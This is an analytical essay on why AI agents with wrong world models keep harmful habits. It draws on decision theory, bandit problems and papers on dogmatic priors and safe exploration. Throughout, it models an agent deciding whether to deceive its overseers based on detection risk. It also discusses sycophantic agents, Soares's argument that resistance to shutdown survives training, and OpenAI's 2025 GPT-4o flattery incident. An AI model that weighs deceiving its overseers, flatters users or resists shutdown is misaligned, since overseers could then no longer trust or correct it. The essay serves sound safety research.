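Xu and colleagues extend the result to fabrication, which they call hallucination, by relabelling the two actions. The agent chooses between an answer that is false but fluent and confident, and one that is true but perhaps hesitant. The false answer wins approval with probability p_F and the true one with probability p_T. The agent again assumes that these probabilities add up to one, this time because it confuses fluency with accuracy. All the earlier results follow, so the agent is certain to be truthful only if p_T is above 0.5 and p_F is below it.

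Suppose a reward model approves 70 per cent of invented answers and 80 per cent of truthful ones. An agent that always invents will expect truthful answers to win approval only 30 per cent of the time. It would have to be truthful in more than 40 per cent of its answers before it expected truthful answers to win approval more often than invented ones. The paper treats simple deception in the same way, with an agent that can either give a plausible false answer that people would find hard to check or admit that it does not know.

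The paper describes this step as a conceptual generalisation rather than a new theorem, and everything said about the threshold of 0.5 also applies to it. If annotators choose directly between the invented answer and the truthful one, the rates add up to one and the agent learns them correctly.

The model also covers only some fabrications. It requires an agent that can tell which answer is true but picks a false one because it expects more approval. A system that gives a wrong date because it learned the wrong date isn't making this choice, nor is one that could state the truth just as fluently. The model is more plausible for a system that has a usable sense of when it doesn't know something and can either admit this or bluff.

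### Deception as a misjudged risk

For more serious deception, Xu and colleagues use a different model, in which the agent misjudges a danger rather than the tastes of its users. It can act honestly, which always pays 10, or deceive, which pays 100 if it succeeds and −100 if its overseers catch it. If the agent thinks the risk of detection is θ, it expects deception to pay

100 · (1 − θ) − 100 · θ = 100 − 200 · θ

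This equals 10 at the critical risk, θ = 0.45. The agent prefers deception when the risk is below that value and honesty when it is above. Xu and colleagues assume that the true risk is higher than the critical risk, so deception is a mistake by the agent's own standard.

The agent's model class is the range of risks it can believe in. If it never deceives, it learns nothing about the risk, because every belief in the range fits its experience equally well. If it deceives repeatedly, its belief moves to the true risk, or to the nearest end of the range if the true risk lies outside it.

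Xu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent by where this range lies. The ranges below come from their experiments. If the true risk is 0.7, for example, deception yields −40 on average.

| Agent | Risks it can believe in | Belief after repeated deception | What it then expects deception to pay | Rationalizable actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 80 | Deception |
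| Conflicted | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.6 | −20 | Both |
| Pessimistic | 0.9 to 1 | 0.9 | −80 | Honesty |

The overconfident agent deceives forever because every risk it can imagine is well below 0.45. The pessimistic agent finds even the lowest risk it can imagine too high, so it never deceives, and it would stay honest even if nobody were watching. The paper therefore proposes building agents with pessimistic beliefs of this kind. It calls the conflicted agent's honesty brittle because deception remains rationalizable for that agent.

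Xu and colleagues describe a trapped agent as being in a "self-confirming equilibrium", where its actions produce data that reinforce its wrong model. This description fits the agent that always agrees with users, whose predictions about agreement are correct, but not the overconfident deceiver, which expects its overseers to catch it one time in ten when they actually catch it seven times in ten. After ten attempts, the deceiver's records will typically be about 30,000 times more likely under the true risk than under its belief. Its behaviour is still a Berk–Nash equilibrium because, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) points out, that concept requires only that the misfit be the smallest available, not that it be zero. Unlike the hidden misfit of the agent that always agrees, the deceiver's misfit is visible in its records.

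### Which deception lasts

The conflicted agent's deception does not last if the agent learns by Bayes' rule. Suppose it begins with equal weight on every risk of being caught from 0.1 to 0.6. Its average estimate is 0.35, so it expects deception to yield 30 and tries it. If its overseers catch it, the estimate rises to 0.41, which is still low enough for it to try again. If they catch it again, the estimate rises to 0.452 and it stops. Some early successes could keep it going for longer. But if it continued, its overseers would catch it about 70 per cent of the time, so its estimate would move towards 0.6, and it would come to prefer honesty long before the estimate got that high.

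Deception is still rationalizable for this agent. An agent that had always been honest would know nothing about the risk, so a belief that the risk is 0.1 would fit its experience as well as any other, and that belief would justify deception. But an agent with that belief would deceive, and would soon have the experience to correct it. A more demanding result by Fudenberg and colleagues rules out settling on deception here, because the models that best fit the results of deceiving do not justify it. The conflicted agent's deception is self-correcting in the sense used here, as long as the agent remembers its earlier attempts. The first attempt could still do serious damage.

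The conflicted agent also shows that the true risk matters more than Xu and colleagues suggest. They argue that an agent's long-run behaviour depends on the critical risk and the range of risks it can believe in, and that raising the true chance of detection cannot guarantee safety unless the agent is pessimistic. This is right for the overconfident agent. But if the true risk facing the conflicted agent is only 0.3, deception yields 40 on average, and if the agent tries it enough, it will learn the correct risk and keep deceiving. If its overseers raise the risk to 0.7, it will learn that too, and stop. Both actions are rationalizable at either level of risk, so the set of rationalizable actions stays the same even though the higher risk makes deception temporary rather than lasting.

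Xu and colleagues also say that whether the agent's model is misspecified is "irrelevant" to which actions are rationalizable. Given their assumption about the true risk, this holds for the other two agents. The conflicted agent will stop deceiving whether the true risk is 0.5, which is inside its range, or 0.7, which is outside it. The pessimistic agent stays honest whether or not the true risk is inside its range.

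But the overconfident agent is always misspecified. The highest risk it can believe in is below the critical risk, and the true risk is by assumption above the critical risk, so its range never includes the true risk. If its range ran from 0 to 0.7 instead of 0 to 0.1, and the true risk were 0.7, it would become a conflicted agent and eventually stop deceiving. In this model, then, deception that is bad for the agent can last only if the agent's model class excludes the truth. Excluding the truth is not enough, as in the case of the conflicted agent facing a risk of 0.7, because the best-fit model must also put the risk below 0.45.

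## The view that experience corrects false beliefs

The conflicted deceiver gave up deception because its overseers kept catching it. On one view of AI, experience corrects most false beliefs in this way, because an agent that acts on them gets results it did not expect and learns from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued for this view in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. When an agent has a wrong belief, he wrote, "reality hits back at your wrong predictions". If its way of forming beliefs is faulty, it will predict badly, and training that penalises bad predictions will tend to repair the fault. These corrections all push the agent towards the same beliefs, because there is roughly one right answer about what the environment is like.

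Yudkowsky thinks that nothing comparable corrects goals. An agent whose goal matches its designers' wishes in every training case gets a perfect score, however much the two differ elsewhere. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares imagines a developer that trains its AI not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let its operators shut it down. When the system becomes far more capable, he expects the lesson about bad situations to carry over to new settings, because accurate thinking is useful almost everywhere. He expects the lesson about shutdown to fail, because being shut down interferes with almost any goal.

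Neither of them finds this comforting, since accurate beliefs make an agent with bad goals more dangerous. Others dispute their claim about goals, and *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises farther than capabilities. But the claim about beliefs can be judged separately. If it is right, the traps described so far should be rare or short-lived. The overconfident deceiver, which cannot believe that its risk of detection is high, makes almost exactly the mistake that Soares expects training to remove.

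The argument has two gaps. First, an agent can discover errors only in the predictions it tests, and the chatbot that always agrees with its users correctly predicts how often they approve. Second, an agent may keep making wrong predictions because it has no better hypothesis to switch to, as happens to the coin learner who was sure of 0.6. Soares's example also relies on the developers, rather than the agent's own learning, to correct the error.

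### When the truth is among the candidates

Statisticians have worked out when a Bayesian learner will find the truth. The oldest guarantee, due to Joseph Doob, covers every possible truth except for a set to which the learner's own initial beliefs give zero probability. As Esponda and Pouzo point out, the actual truth may lie in that set. Lorraine Schwartz gave firmer conditions in 1965:

1. The learner gives some initial weight to the models within any given KL divergence of the truth, however small.
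2. Statistical tests exist that can tell the truth from the models outside its neighbourhood, with error rates that fall to zero as data accumulate.

If both hold, the learner's belief converges on the truth.

A learner can correct a false belief even if it initially gives the truth very little weight. Suppose the coin learner adds 0.5 to its list, but starts with odds of a million to one in favour of 0.6. Each toss of a fair coin moves the log odds towards 0.5 by about 0.020 on average, so the learner will consider the two values equally likely after about 680 tosses. After another 680, the odds will typically be a million to one in favour of 0.5. If the learner starts by giving 0.5 zero weight, the weight will stay at zero however many tosses it sees.

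The best argument for expecting large neural networks to correct themselves is that they can represent possibilities that simpler models exclude. Mathematicians have known since 1989 that a big enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. The flight instructor's model could not represent the possibility that a good first score might fail to carry over, and the sycophantic agent's model could not represent users approving of both agreement and honesty. A large network needs neither restriction. With enough data on both agreeable and honest answers, it can learn a separate approval rate for each.

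However, the theorem about networks concerns what they can represent, and training may not find the best representation. The theorem also covers only functions of the network's inputs, so it doesn't guarantee an accurate model when those inputs leave out something that matters. Finally, an approximation is still slightly wrong, and a slight error was enough to mislead the woman trying to learn her own ability.

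Schwartz's second condition is also harder to meet when the learner chooses its own data. A learner's beliefs don't affect how a coin lands, but the instructor who criticises everyone never sees how people respond to praise.

### Comparing a model with a rival

Unlike these Bayesian learners, people sometimes abandon the theories they started with. Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, asked which wrong models would survive if agents could do the same. Ba's agent has a current model and a rival, and starts with beliefs about the unknown quantities in each. It acts on the current model and tracks the Bayes factor, which is the probability of all the data so far under the rival divided by their probability under the current model. It switches to the rival when this ratio exceeds a threshold greater than one, and switches back if the ratio later falls below the inverse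 of the threshold. Ba cites statisticians who recommend treating a ratio of 20 as strong evidence. Ba counts a model as persisting if there is some chance that the agent will eventually settle on it for good.

Ba's main example is an artist who resembles the overconfident worker. His average sales are (effort + talent) × demand. His talent is 1 and demand is 2. Efforts of 0, 1 and 2 cost him 0, 1.5 and 5, so he does best with an effort of 1.

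Suppose he thinks he has no talent. At an effort of 1 he sells 4, infers that demand is 4 and raises his effort to 2. He then sells 6, infers that demand is 3 and goes back to 1. No single level of demand explains both results, but a rival model with the right talent explains them perfectly. The Bayes factor therefore grows without limit, and he will drop his model however high his threshold is.

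Now suppose he thinks his talent is 2. When he sells 4 at an effort of 1, he infers that demand is 1.33, which is too low to justify any effort. With no effort he sells 2, and infers that demand is 1. His model now predicts sales of (0 + 2) × 1 and the correct model predicts (0 + 1) × 2, both of which equal 2. The Bayes factor therefore stops changing, and unless it has already crossed the threshold, he will keep the wrong model permanently and earn a fifth less than he could.

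Ba proved a general version of this. For at least some initial beliefs, a model can persist against every possible rival, including the truth, if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that the agent has some chance of reaching and never leaving. In such an equilibrium, the agent doesn't observe the model's misfit. A model whose misfit stays visible cannot persist even against all the models close to it, because shifting its predictions slightly towards the truth produces a model that fits better. This holds at any threshold, so an agent with a high threshold takes longer to give up such a model but eventually does.

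The threshold does affect which initial beliefs let a wrong model persist. Suppose the artist has never made any effort, and the rival is the true model. His estimate that demand is 1 then gives everything he has seen the same probability as the true model does. If he gave that estimate an initial weight of w, his model as a whole gives the data at least w times the probability that the true model does, so the Bayes factor cannot exceed 1/w. With a threshold of 20, any weight above 5 per cent is enough for him to keep the wrong model.

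This can favour simple wrong models over complicated correct ones. If a correct model spreads its initial weight evenly over 100 possible values, the true value gets only 1 per cent, so a run of unusual data could lead the agent to abandon the model. If the agent then adopts a simple wrong model whose errors don't show up in the data it sees, it may never switch back. Lowering the threshold for switching makes the agent more likely to abandon wrong models, but also correct ones.

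These results imply different outcomes for the overconfident deceiver and the chatbot that always agrees. Suppose the deceiver starts with equal weight on every risk of detection from 0 to 0.1, and has a rival model that puts the risk at its true value of 0.7. If its overseers catch its first attempt, the Bayes factor in favour of the rival is 14. If they also catch the second, the factor rises to 147, and the deceiver switches models and stops deceiving. The chatbot would not be corrected in this way even by a rival model with both approval rates right, because the rival and its current model both predict that 60 per cent of its agreeing answers will win approval.

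The deceiver will correct its false belief only if it considers a suitable rival model. Ba also studied agents that consider only rivals of a particular form, such as other linear models, and found that a visibly wrong model can persist if it fits better than nearby models of the same form. A deceiver that considers only other risks below 0.1 will go on deceiving.

### Evidence that the agent ignores

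Ba's agent compares its models on all the data it has. *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors* (Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein, 2023) studies agents who look only at the data that, under their model, are useful for their decisions. These agents can see the payoff of every option, including those they did not choose, so their errors don't come from a lack of experimentation. They give up their model if the data they notice eventually become infinitely more likely under an alternative, usually the correct model, than under their own.

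One of the paper's examples is a patient who takes a cold medicine that does nothing. Suppose seven in ten colds clear up within a week with or without it, but she is certain that only three in ten do without it. She is unsure how well the medicine works, so she tracks the colds she treats and correctly learns that seven in ten clear up within a week. She doesn't track the colds she leaves untreated, because she thinks she already knows how many clear up that fast. Tracking twenty or so untreated colds would probably expose her mistake.

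If she had been wrong but unsure about untreated colds, she would have counted them and learned the truth. Confidence therefore helps an error persist. A large error can also outlast a small one, because someone who badly underestimates a factor's importance may never see a reason to measure it, while someone who underestimates it slightly may want an exact figure.

Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues also found that errors that leave out something relevant can persist whatever the agent's goal. They cite a study of Indonesian seaweed farmers who persistently ignored pod size, although they had plenty of data from which they could have learned that it mattered. An agent that draws needless distinctions is more likely to notice its error, because it watches the variables in question and finds that they make no difference.

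The flight instructor never makes the plot that would expose her error, because she is certain she knows what it would show. An automated check could make the plot if somebody thought to ask for it. But Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues warn that delegating to an algorithm can also keep an error from being found. The person uses the algorithm to answer the question they thought was sufficient, and no longer handles the data that might have shown them it was the wrong question.

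### Better models that lead to worse actions

An agent that finds a better-fitting model may still behave no better. In *Which misspecifications persist?*, Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) study a large population in which people inherit a model, fit it to the previous generation's results and choose the action that seems best. Models whose users earn more become more common, because those users have more offspring or because other people imitate them. Fudenberg and Lanzani start with a population that shares one model, give a few people a wider version of it, and ask whether the old behaviour persists.

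The old behaviour survives any switch to a wider model if the misfit is hidden, because the old model already fits the data the agent sees. If the misfit is visible and the wider model includes the truth, the old behaviour survives only if it was already the best available. A wider model may also fit the data better but still exclude the truth, in which case the outcome depends on how agents use it.

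In one example, people pay tax of one-sixth on income up to 5⅓ and eleven-twelfths on anything above that. They choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5, and their income equals their effort plus noise. Everybody wrongly believes that tax is a fixed share of income. At an effort of 5, they pay about a fifth of their income on average, so they think the last unit of effort brings in about 0.8 after tax, when it brings in about 0.67. They therefore choose 5, although the best effort is 4.

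A few people then allow for a tax rate that rises with income, which it does, and their model fits the data better. But their data come from incomes around 5⅓, where the rate jumps, so they conclude that it rises steeply everywhere and cut their effort to 3. They earn less than the people who work too hard, and their model does not spread.

Whether a wider model helps can depend on small differences in the data. Fudenberg and Lanzani consider a version of the monopolist's problem in which sellers charge the better price, 2, in 35 cases out of 36. Newcomers who allow slightly wider ranges for their estimates conclude that demand is stronger than everyone thought, so they charge 10, which earns much less. In other equilibria of the same problem, sellers charge 10 more often. If they do so in more than about 3 per cent of cases, the newcomers have better evidence of how customers react to high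 prices. They conclude that customers are more sensitive to price, and so charge 2.

A slightly wider model also cannot dislodge an equilibrium in which one action is the single best choice under every best-fit model. The newcomers' estimates change a little, but they choose the same action. In the same position, Ba's agent might well switch to a neighbouring model that fits better and still act exactly as before. Its beliefs would have improved, but the people its behaviour affects would be no better off.

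Newcomers can help even if they do badly themselves. If the old model already allows that some unused action may be best, and the newcomers try that action, everyone else can learn from the results without changing their model. Variety in preferences can help in a similar way. Fudenberg and Lanzani suggest that a closed group of people with the same preferences is more likely to keep its errors, because they all act alike and so learn only about what they already do.

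### Doubt without a better model

An agent may also become more careful because its models keep failing, even if it has nothing to replace them with. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, modelled an agent of this kind. For each model q that it considers, it imagines an opponent who can replace q's predictions with less favourable ones, p, but pays a penalty that rises with the KL divergence between the two. Given q, the agent values an action at

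min over p of { expected payoff under p + KL(p ‖ q) / λ }

and it averages these values using its beliefs about q. The number λ measures its doubt. When λ is close to zero, the penalty is so high that the opponent hardly changes anything, and the agent simply maximises its expected payoff. As λ grows, the agent comes closer to planning for the worst case.

In Lanzani's main rule, the agent compares its own best model with the best model from a much broader set. It measures how much better the broader set's model fits its data, as the average difference in log-likelihood per observation, and divides this by a constant, c, to get λ. The agent therefore loses its doubts if its models predict well and becomes more cautious if they keep failing.

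This rule would make the overconfident deceiver honest in most periods, even though it still could not believe in a risk above 0.1. The divergence between the true risk of 0.7 and its best-fit model is 1.03 per attempt. If c is 1, a few failed attempts raise λ far above 0.019, the level beyond which it prefers to be honest. But honesty always yields 10, as it expects, so each honest period lowers its average misfit and its doubt about its model, until it tries deception again. In the long run it deceives about once in 53 periods and averages about 9 per period, compared with −40 if it never doubted its model and 10 if it were always honest.

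Lanzani uses similar cycles to explain changes in monetary policy. A central bank follows a cautious policy whose effects its models predict well, so it gains confidence in the models and tries a more aggressive policy. When the models fail, it returns to the cautious policy. Such cycles may be tolerable for a central bank, but an AI system that returned to a dangerous action once in 53 periods would still need outside control.

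Lanzani proved that the rule has two good properties if c is small enough. The agent's long-run average payoff is at most slightly below the payoff it could guarantee itself whatever happened. And if one of its models is nearly right about every action, it loses almost nothing beyond what an agent whose model class contains the truth can lose through hidden errors. No rule that is always far more lenient or far more demanding has both properties in every decision problem. If a very lenient agent settles on an action whose results its models cannot match, that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as it would be if the agent had never doubted its models. A very demanding agent in the same position ends up planning for the worst case.

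There is some evidence that people discount models they don't fully trust. Lanzani cites a study of taxpayers in which about 40 per cent held beliefs consistent with mistakenly treating tax as a fixed share of income, but 20 per cent fewer acted on them. Doubt would explain this, because working more exposes people to more of a tax bill they don't understand.

But a cautious agent can still be wrong, and Lanzani shows that doubt can strengthen some biases, including a buyer's failure to notice the link between sellers' prices and the quality of their goods. Doubt also has no effect on hidden misfit. The predictions of the chatbot that always agrees come true, so it becomes less doubtful over time.

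### What correction requires

Taken together, these results suggest that experience will correct harmful behaviour caused by a wrong model if all of the following hold:

- **The agent can reach a better model.** Its class includes the truth, as in Schwartz's theorem, or it can switch to a suitable rival, as in Ba's framework.
- **Its behaviour produces data on which the two models disagree.** Otherwise even the truth may fail to displace the wrong model, as both Ba and Fudenberg and Lanzani found.
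- **It examines those data.** Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues showed that an agent can have the evidence in its records and never use it.
- **The better model leads to a better action.** The true model does, judged by the agent's own payoff, but the taxpayers' example shows that a model which merely fits better may not.

An agent that doubts its models in the way Lanzani describes can improve without finding a better model, as long as its predictions visibly fail and it has a safe action to fall back on.

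## The view that the cause is missing experience

The instructor who criticised everyone had considered the correct model of praise, but she kept a false belief because she lacked the experience to correct it. On one view, harmful behaviour often persists for the same reason, so the agent needs more experience rather than better models.

### Giving up the better option

The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay out at different, unknown rates. A player learns about a lever only by pulling it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a seller who chooses between prices instead of levers and does not know how demand depends on price. Even a seller who follows the best possible plan may never learn which price is better.

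Suppose a shopkeeper earns 50 pence per customer on average at her usual price. At a higher price she would earn a pound per sale, and she thinks it equally likely that six or four customers in ten would pay it, so it would earn her either 60 or 40 pence per customer on average. Each sale at the higher price multiplies the odds that it is better than her usual price by 1.5, and each refusal divides them by 1.5. She is patient, and values income from each customer at 99 per cent of the same income from the customer before.

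Her best plan is to charge the higher price until refusals outnumber sales by six, then go back to her usual price. By then the odds are about 11 to one against the higher price. But if six customers in ten would pay it, there is a 9 per cent chance that refusals will outnumber sales by six at some point. She learns nothing about the higher price from sales at her usual one, so once she has gone back she never changes her mind.

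| Value of each customer relative to the one before | Lead of refusals over sales at which she gives up | Chance that she gives up the better price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.999 | 11 | 1.2% |

A more patient agent is less likely to make the mistake but can still make it. Francetich and Kreps (2023), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II*, note that this holds for bandit problems with independent options in general, when the agent gives later rewards less weight.

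The shopkeeper isn't being careless. If many shopkeepers started with her beliefs and her patience, 92 per cent of those who gave up would be right to. The other 8 per cent would be wrong, but they could find that out only by paying for tests they expect not to be worth the money.

For more complicated beliefs, the statistician John Gittins found a general solution. His index for an uncertain option is the sure payoff per period that the agent would find equally attractive. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) explains that the agent should experiment while the index is above the sure payoff it can get elsewhere. Suppose an agent values each reward at 75 per cent of the one before, and initially considers every possible success rate equally likely. By the values reproduced in *Gittens Index* (2019), its index is 0.62, so it will pass up a sure payoff of 0.5 to try the option. If the first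 try fails, the index drops to 0.43 and the agent takes the sure payoff from then on. The agent therefore has a one in five chance of permanently abandoning an option that succeeds 80 per cent of the time after a single try.

Patience also helps only if the agent that runs an experiment gets to use the result. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, modelled a series of agents who each make a few decisions and pass their results on to the next. One intended application is people who try out prompts for an AI system and share what works. Each agent may experiment a little for its own benefit, but for any fixed number of decisions per agent, there is some chance that the whole series gives up on the better option. The expected total loss therefore grows in proportion to time, and the researchers conclude that someone outside the series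 has to drive exploration.

Banihashem and colleagues cite earlier work on exceptions, in which agents never experiment deliberately but still do nearly as well as possible because the situations they face vary enough to make them try different things.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Learning can be even harder when the data come from other people's choices. A buyer who knows that a seller is learning may refuse a price he would otherwise accept, to seem less keen. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* finds that such a seller often does best by charging prices that reveal nothing.

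Such learning can settle into a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines this as a state in which each player's strategy is the best response to his beliefs about the other players, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens when all of them play their strategies. A player may still be wrong about what would happen if he did something else.

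Suppose an accountant finds a mistake in last year's figures. Saying nothing is worth 0 to her. Reporting it is worth 2 if her manager thanks her and −5 if he punishes her, and she thinks the two are equally likely. She expects reporting to be worth −1.5, so she keeps quiet. The manager would always thank her, but she never learns this because she keeps quiet. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard equilibrium in game theory, she would have to be right about how he would respond, so she would report the mistake.

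The accountant's model class is correctly specified, since it includes the possibility that her manager would say thank you. Esponda and Pouzo stress that self-confirming equilibrium does not depend on misspecification. But the definition of such an equilibrium leaves open how the accountant came to fear her manager. The shopkeeper's mistake began with a run of bad luck, whereas an agent that starts out afraid enough may never experiment.

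### An agent that expects disaster

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows an extreme case of this in AIXI, an idealised mathematical model of a learning agent that Hutter had proposed earlier. AIXI gives some initial weight to every environment that a computer program could describe, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and chooses actions to maximise its expected future reward. Nobody could build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computation. But if its environment is computable, its model class includes the true environment.

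Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the possible actions and observations are finite in number, and that the agent discounts the future enough for total reward to be finite. Measure the value of a policy as the discounted average of its future rewards, so that this too lies between 0 and 1. Now take any computable policy, however foolish, and any positive number ε. Leike and Hutter proved that some initial belief makes the policy's next action the only optimal one whenever two conditions hold:

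1. The agent has followed the policy so far.
2. By an ordinary belief of the same kind, chosen beforehand, following the policy from now on is worth more than ε.

They call this initial belief a dogmatic prior. To build it, they add one further environment to the ordinary belief. This environment behaves exactly as the ordinary belief predicts while the agent follows the policy, and pays nothing for ever after the first deviation. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. They give hell a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary belief a weight of ε/2, so the odds on hell are 1/ε to one. A deviation is then worth at most

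0 × 1/(1 + ε) + 1 × ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε)

which is less than ε. With ε = 0.1, for example, the odds are ten to one, and a deviation is worth at most 0.09 even if the ordinary belief promises perfect rewards afterwards. The policy is worth more than 0.1, so the agent follows it.

Experience never changes these odds, because both hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the agent obeys. The agent therefore can't overcome initial odds of even ten to one against the truth. The coin learner overcame odds of a million to one because it kept seeing the results of new flips, whatever it believed.

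The resulting behaviour may be very poor. In an example from Leike and Hutter, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each binary digit it predicts correctly, and one policy gets only every third digit right. Guessing at random would do better, but an agent with the dogmatic prior for that policy would keep following it.

The theorem shows only that such priors exist. Someone has to choose the prior to suit the policy, and Leike and Hutter consider the priors they construct unnatural, although they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural prior. But the distortion need not be large. With ε = 0.1, every environment keeps at least a twentieth of its original weight. The result also extends beyond AIXI to Bayesian agents with many smaller model classes.

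There are two exceptions. An agent that cares only about its next reward can still learn to predict a sequence, because a threat about the more distant future doesn't affect it. Bayesian agents learn to act optimally if they can always get from any state to any other and they look further and further ahead over time.

A dogmatic prior can also protect a good policy. Similarly, the pessimistic agent of Xu and colleagues never deceives its overseers because it is sure that they would catch it.

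### The price of trying everything

A single deviation would correct the dogmatic agent's belief that deviating leads to hell. The reward in hell is always zero, so one positive reward after a deviation would prove that the agent is not there. But some actions do have irreversible consequences, and an agent that hasn't tried an action may be unable to tell whether the danger is real.

Leike and Hutter point out that agents with an extra drive to explore can escape a bad prior. One of these, BayesExp, eventually performs as well as possible on average in every computable environment. To do so, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

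Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that this danger applies to any agent that is certain to become optimal eventually, whichever computable environment it is in. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get almost perfect rewards for ever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability one, either the event happens or the agent loses all recognisable opportunities to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world could become unable to destroy itself only by losing most of its abilities.

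The proof starts from the fact that such an agent must try everything again and again. Suppose it tried some course of action only a thousand times. Everything it had seen would be consistent with a computable environment in which the next attempt would have brought perfect rewards for ever. To be certain of becoming optimal in every environment, the agent must therefore try again. If each attempt carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 per cent chance of surviving 1,000.

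One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on a great deal.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would make the same choice as the boy. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but that step may never come. The agent starts by assigning a 50 per cent probability to "never". If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, that probability rises to about 99 per cent. Trying again would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops exploring and won't find out if the action starts giving rewards at step 200. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

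If some actions might be fatal, the theorem rules out a general policy of exploring until the agent is certain it has found the best one. The shopkeeper can still test a price without risking her shop, and an agent that needs to do well only in a limited range of environments has no reason to try everything.

### Learning from a mentor

Someone who already knows the dangers can supply some of the missing experience. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that lets a mentor choose its action whenever it explores. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching the mentor. They proved that the probability of handing over control falls to zero, and that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor.

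In tests, Mentee moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls, machines that dispensed rewards, and traps it could not escape. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than both the mentor and three agents that explored for themselves. Those agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor in about 7 per cent of its steps.

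The guarantee does not make Mentee safe overall, because Mentee may still enter a trap it has misjudged when it acts on its own. The guarantee also extends only to the mentor's level of performance. For example, a flight instructor who learned from a colleague who never praises anyone would still know nothing about praise. The proof assumes that Mentee's model classes contain both the true environment and the mentor's way of behaving, so it doesn't cover a misspecified agent.

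How much help an agent needs depends on whether it can generalise from the mentor's answers. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) treated the payoff in each round as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiplied the payoffs to get the overall chance. They showed that in general an agent must either ask for help constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn without danger, the agent can also learn it when catastrophe is possible, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help falls towards zero.

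*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) reports a similar result for agents whose actions change the situations they face later, sometimes irreversibly. The agent applies what it learns from the mentor in one state to similar states. This is reasonable only if states that look similar to the agent are similar in the ways that matter, and an agent with a wrong model might also misjudge which states are similar.

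### Telling missing experience from a wrong model class

If the shopkeeper went on charging one customer in a hundred the higher price after giving up on it, she would soon discover her mistake. The odds would return to even after about 30 such trials on average. If the higher price were in fact worse, doing this would cost her only a tenth of a penny per customer.

When the model class contains the true model, learning it depends on the number of informative trials. The true model has zero divergence from the data whatever the agent does, so informative trials favour it on average and routine data never count against it in the long run. The agent can therefore explore less and less often and still learn the truth, as long as the number of informative trials keeps growing.

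In a misspecified agent, the best-fit model depends on how often the agent takes each action. Experiments therefore have little influence if they make up a small share of its trials, however many it accumulates. For example, the sycophantic agent was honest in one answer out of ten and still preferred to agree.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that an equilibrium holds firmly only if its action is the best choice under every best-fit model, which leads to the same difference. If the agent's class of models includes the truth, the truth is one of the best-fit models, so an action that is bad by the agent's own standard can't hold firmly. It may still last for ever if nothing disturbs it, as the shopkeeper's usual price does.

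Some persistent errors are not caused by missing experience. The overconfident deceiver keeps trying to deceive its overseers and they keep catching it, so more attempts would teach it nothing new.

If the avoided action is safe to try, developers could make an agent take it many times and then let it choose freely. If the agent has kept and used the results but still returns to its old habit, missing experience was not the cause. A lasting change is harder to interpret, because the sycophantic agent whose users usually approve of both answers can also settle on honesty after enough honest answers, even though its model of those users is still wrong.

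## The view that the fault lies in the reward or the goal

An agent that goes back to a harmful habit after plenty of experience of the alternative may still understand its situation well. On another view, this is the usual case, and capable AI systems misbehave because training rewarded the wrong thing or left them with the wrong goal. Wrong world models are then either a minor cause or a new name for one of these two problems.

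In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a 2024 talk, the Google DeepMind safety researcher Dragan says that around 2015 she feared a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it did not know that people would mind. Language models now know this sort of thing. She now worries that developers cannot reliably turn that knowledge into a training target, so they train on a reward inferred from human feedback, which may be quite different from what people want. At the time of the talk, asking the model what people want did not work well enough. In her example, a model refused to give people an illusion of happiness when asked to explain its answer, but agreed when asked only for a yes or no.

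### A reward for pleasing people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and that the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

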